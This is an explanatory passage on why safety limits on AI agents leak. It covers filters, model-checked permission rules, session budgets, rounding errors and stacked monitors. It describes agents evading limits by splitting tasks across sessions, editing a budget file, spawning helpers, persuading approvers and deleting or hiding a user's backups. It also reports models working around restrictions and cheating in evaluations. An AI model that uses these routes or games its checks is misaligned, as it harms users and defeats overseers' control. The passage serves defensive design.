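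*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues for keeping the filter on after training. It proves that a policy trained with no knowledge of the filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the constraints in mind, provided the same filter is used in training and deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also calls it critical to use the same filter in both, and reports that its policies learn to avoid unnecessary corrections. On this view, the underlying policy can acceptably be unsafe, but the filter must then work for the whole life of the system.

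An approximate safety filter may not provide the guarantees of an ideal one. The filter in *FAITH* (2026) is learned, so a theorem about an ideal filter doesn't cover it. The method in *Turning Safety into Competence* searches for a fixed number of steps for an action that a learned model rates as safe, and switches to a learned fallback if it finds none. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, points out that the definition of "safe" can also go out of date. For instance, a car might keep a following distance chosen for light traffic after traffic has become dense.

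### Checking every state of an agent's skeleton

The ordinary software around a language model is much easier to verify than the model itself. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, applied a model checker to an agent's rules for permissions, budgets and obligations. A model checker starts from the initial state, lists every state that one permitted step can reach, and repeats this from each new state until no more appear. It tests whether the invariants hold in every state.

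Soni's skeleton has 273 reachable states, and five invariants held in all of them. The most important is that the agent can't call a tool without a token issued by a control component for that particular action. Two others are that the agent stays within its budget and that it can't grant itself permission to write.

Exhaustive checking can also confirm statements that fail the two-step proof, such as "t is not 1" for the agent that uses 2 tokens at a time, because the checker visits every state. But there must be few enough states to check them all, so Soni's results cover small models of the system and not runs of unlimited size.

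A checker with a bug might approve everything, so Soni tested this one on five deliberately broken versions of the skeleton. It caught all five and gave the shortest series of steps to each violation. In a separate model of the permission system, it found a planted route around the control component in four steps. The model could also drift from the real program, so Soni compares it with records of what the program does. The comparison accepted a million synthetic records of legal behaviour and rejected one that Soni had constructed to show a bypass.

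The proof doesn't cover the language model or the component that scores each action's risk. Suppose the language model proposes deleting the user's backups and the scoring component rates this as routine. The control component issues a token, the agent uses it, and all five invariants still hold after the backups are gone. The same can happen if the scoring works well but its inputs are false, for example because a tool reports a second copy that doesn't exist.

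Only testing can provide evidence about those parts. In Soni's run with a 7-billion-parameter language model, the system blocked all 432 attempts to make the agent act on planted instructions. Soni wrote these tests too, and plans a public challenge for outside attackers.

### Outside the accounts

Even a constraint that holds exactly may not limit what the designer cares about. A closed system's total energy stays constant, but a refrigerator isn't a closed system, and it cools its contents by heating the kitchen. An agent can similarly stay within its budget by using resources the budget doesn't count, such as by keeping notes in a shared document or persuading a colleague to run a week-long job. It can also evade a penalty on its own power by creating a helper.

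The designer can extend the accounts to cover the document and the colleague's computer, but an agent that does useful work will always have to affect something outside its accounts.

Limits that reset each session leave a similar gap. An agent allowed to spend $50 per session can save its progress, end the session and schedule another, so over 20 sessions it can spend $1,000 without exceeding the limit. Wu and colleagues list this kind of splitting as an attack, because an agent can divide a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless to a monitor with no memory. A running total across sessions closes the gap, as long as the agent can't start again under a new name.

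### Numerical error

Small rounding errors can defeat a limit if they repeat. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent the next whole number. A meter that counted tokens one at a time in this format would never reach a limit of 20 million. Inexact Sinkhorn sweeps cause a milder form of this problem, because they leave row and column sums slightly off their targets.

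Safety filters have errors of this kind because they act at intervals. Yang and colleagues describe safety with a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If a filter could act continuously, it would be enough to stop h from falling faster than α × h. The permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero near the edge, so h never becomes negative. For steps of length Δt, they prove a weaker bound for a simple moving point:

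h after k steps ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k × (h at the start) − μ/(αΔt).

Here μ is the largest error in one step from assuming that h changes at a constant rate. Suppose h is a distance in metres, α is 1 per second, Δt is 0.01 seconds and μ is 0.0001 metres. The last term is then 0.01 metres, so the bound allows the point to end up a centimetre inside the forbidden area. Shorter steps reduce this distance.

An optimizer can exploit such errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who evolve programs and simulated animals. In one case from the 1990s, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to swim fast. His simulator used a simple method that moves everything in short, straight steps, and its errors grow when motion is fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the resulting errors gave them free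 energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

A weight on a spring shows where the free energy comes from. In suitable units, its energy is proportional to x² + v², where x is its position and v its velocity, and in reality this never changes. A simulated step of length d replaces x with x + dv and v with v − dx, so the new total is

(x + dv)² + (v − dx)² = (1 + d²)(x² + v²).

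The equations of motion conserve energy, but the program that solves them increases it by 0.01% per step when d = 0.01. For a weight that vibrates ten times as fast, the increase is 1% per step, which doubles the energy in about 70 steps.

In another case, a program had to evolve a way of stopping a landing aircraft with as little force as possible. It found that an enormous force would overflow the simulator's number format and register as zero, so it got a perfect score for landings that would have killed the pilot.

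### Changing the meter

A meter can undercount even when nobody tampers with it, as with overruns within a single call and mispriced operations on Ethereum. An agent that can change the meter or its limit can evade the budget more easily. Suppose the limit L is a number in a settings file, and the invariant is "tokens spent ≤ L". An agent that can edit the file can raise L from 10 to 1,000. This step preserves the invariant, because any total up to 10 is also below 1,000. The two-step proof therefore still works, but it no longer shows that spending stays within the original limit. The designer also has to prove that no permitted step changes L.

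Soni's system faces this problem because it proposes changes to its own rules. The component that writes the proposals can only express changes to policy rules, such as a threshold or a list of blocked actions. It can't refer to the tests used to evaluate its proposals, so it can't propose changes to them. The system can adopt stricter rules without approval, but a person has to approve any change that loosens them.

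A separate gate evaluates changes meant to improve the system's abilities. It counts only verified correct answers, and it rejected a change that only made the model more confident. These measures prevent the component from rewriting its evaluator, but enforcement also depends on the person who approves looser rules, and an agent may be able to persuade that person.

### Why agents find the gaps

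Selection kept whichever of Sims's creatures swam fastest, including some that were faster because of errors in the simulator, though none of them intended to cheat. An agent that searches for high-scoring plans selects in the same way. If the best plan within the limits scores 60 and the best plan that uses a gap in them scores 90, the agent does better by using the gap unless finding and exploiting it lowers its score by more than 30 points.

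The search also makes rare gaps easy to find. If one plan in 10,000 uses a gap, a designer who tests ten random plans will almost certainly miss it. An agent that considers a million plans will find about 100 that use it, and will choose one of those if it scores highest. A limit creates pressure to exploit gaps only if it lowers the agent's best score, and the pressure grows with the size of that reduction.

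Designers often forbid each bad plan as they discover it. The agent then switches to its next-best plan, which usually resembles the one just blocked. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the nearest unblocked strategy.

Suppose an agent frees disk space by deleting the user's backups. The designer forbids deletion, so the agent overwrites the backups with empty files. The designer forbids that too, so the agent moves the backups to a temporary folder that the computer clears every night. Each plan scores about as well as the last because the score still gives the backups no value. The designer could instead require that the user be able to restore the backups tomorrow, which rules out all three plans. But checking an outcome is much harder for a program than matching a forbidden command.

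Current models sometimes work around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models did so, with minimal real-world impact. As of December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

### Several limits together

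Limits with gaps can still prevent a lot of harm, especially in combination. If one monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and a second independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both. An agent that can keep trying would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful action through in 100 attempts. But if the monitors stop the agent the first time either one catches an attempt, and it stays stopped until a person has investigated, the chance that any attempt succeeds falls to 1%.

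This arithmetic holds only if the monitors fail for different reasons. If both read the same log, and 5% of harmful actions never appear in it, at least 5% get past both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes several separate checks, some during a task and others afterwards.

A cap on the damage also helps when the monitors fail. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of attempting to send all the money in an account to a criminal. If the account holds $1 million, the expected loss is $100,000, and a monitor that catches 90% of such attempts reduces it to $10,000. If the owner also keeps only $500 in the account, the expected loss is $5, and the owner loses at most $500 even if the monitor fails completely. The bank enforces this cap, so the agent can't change it.
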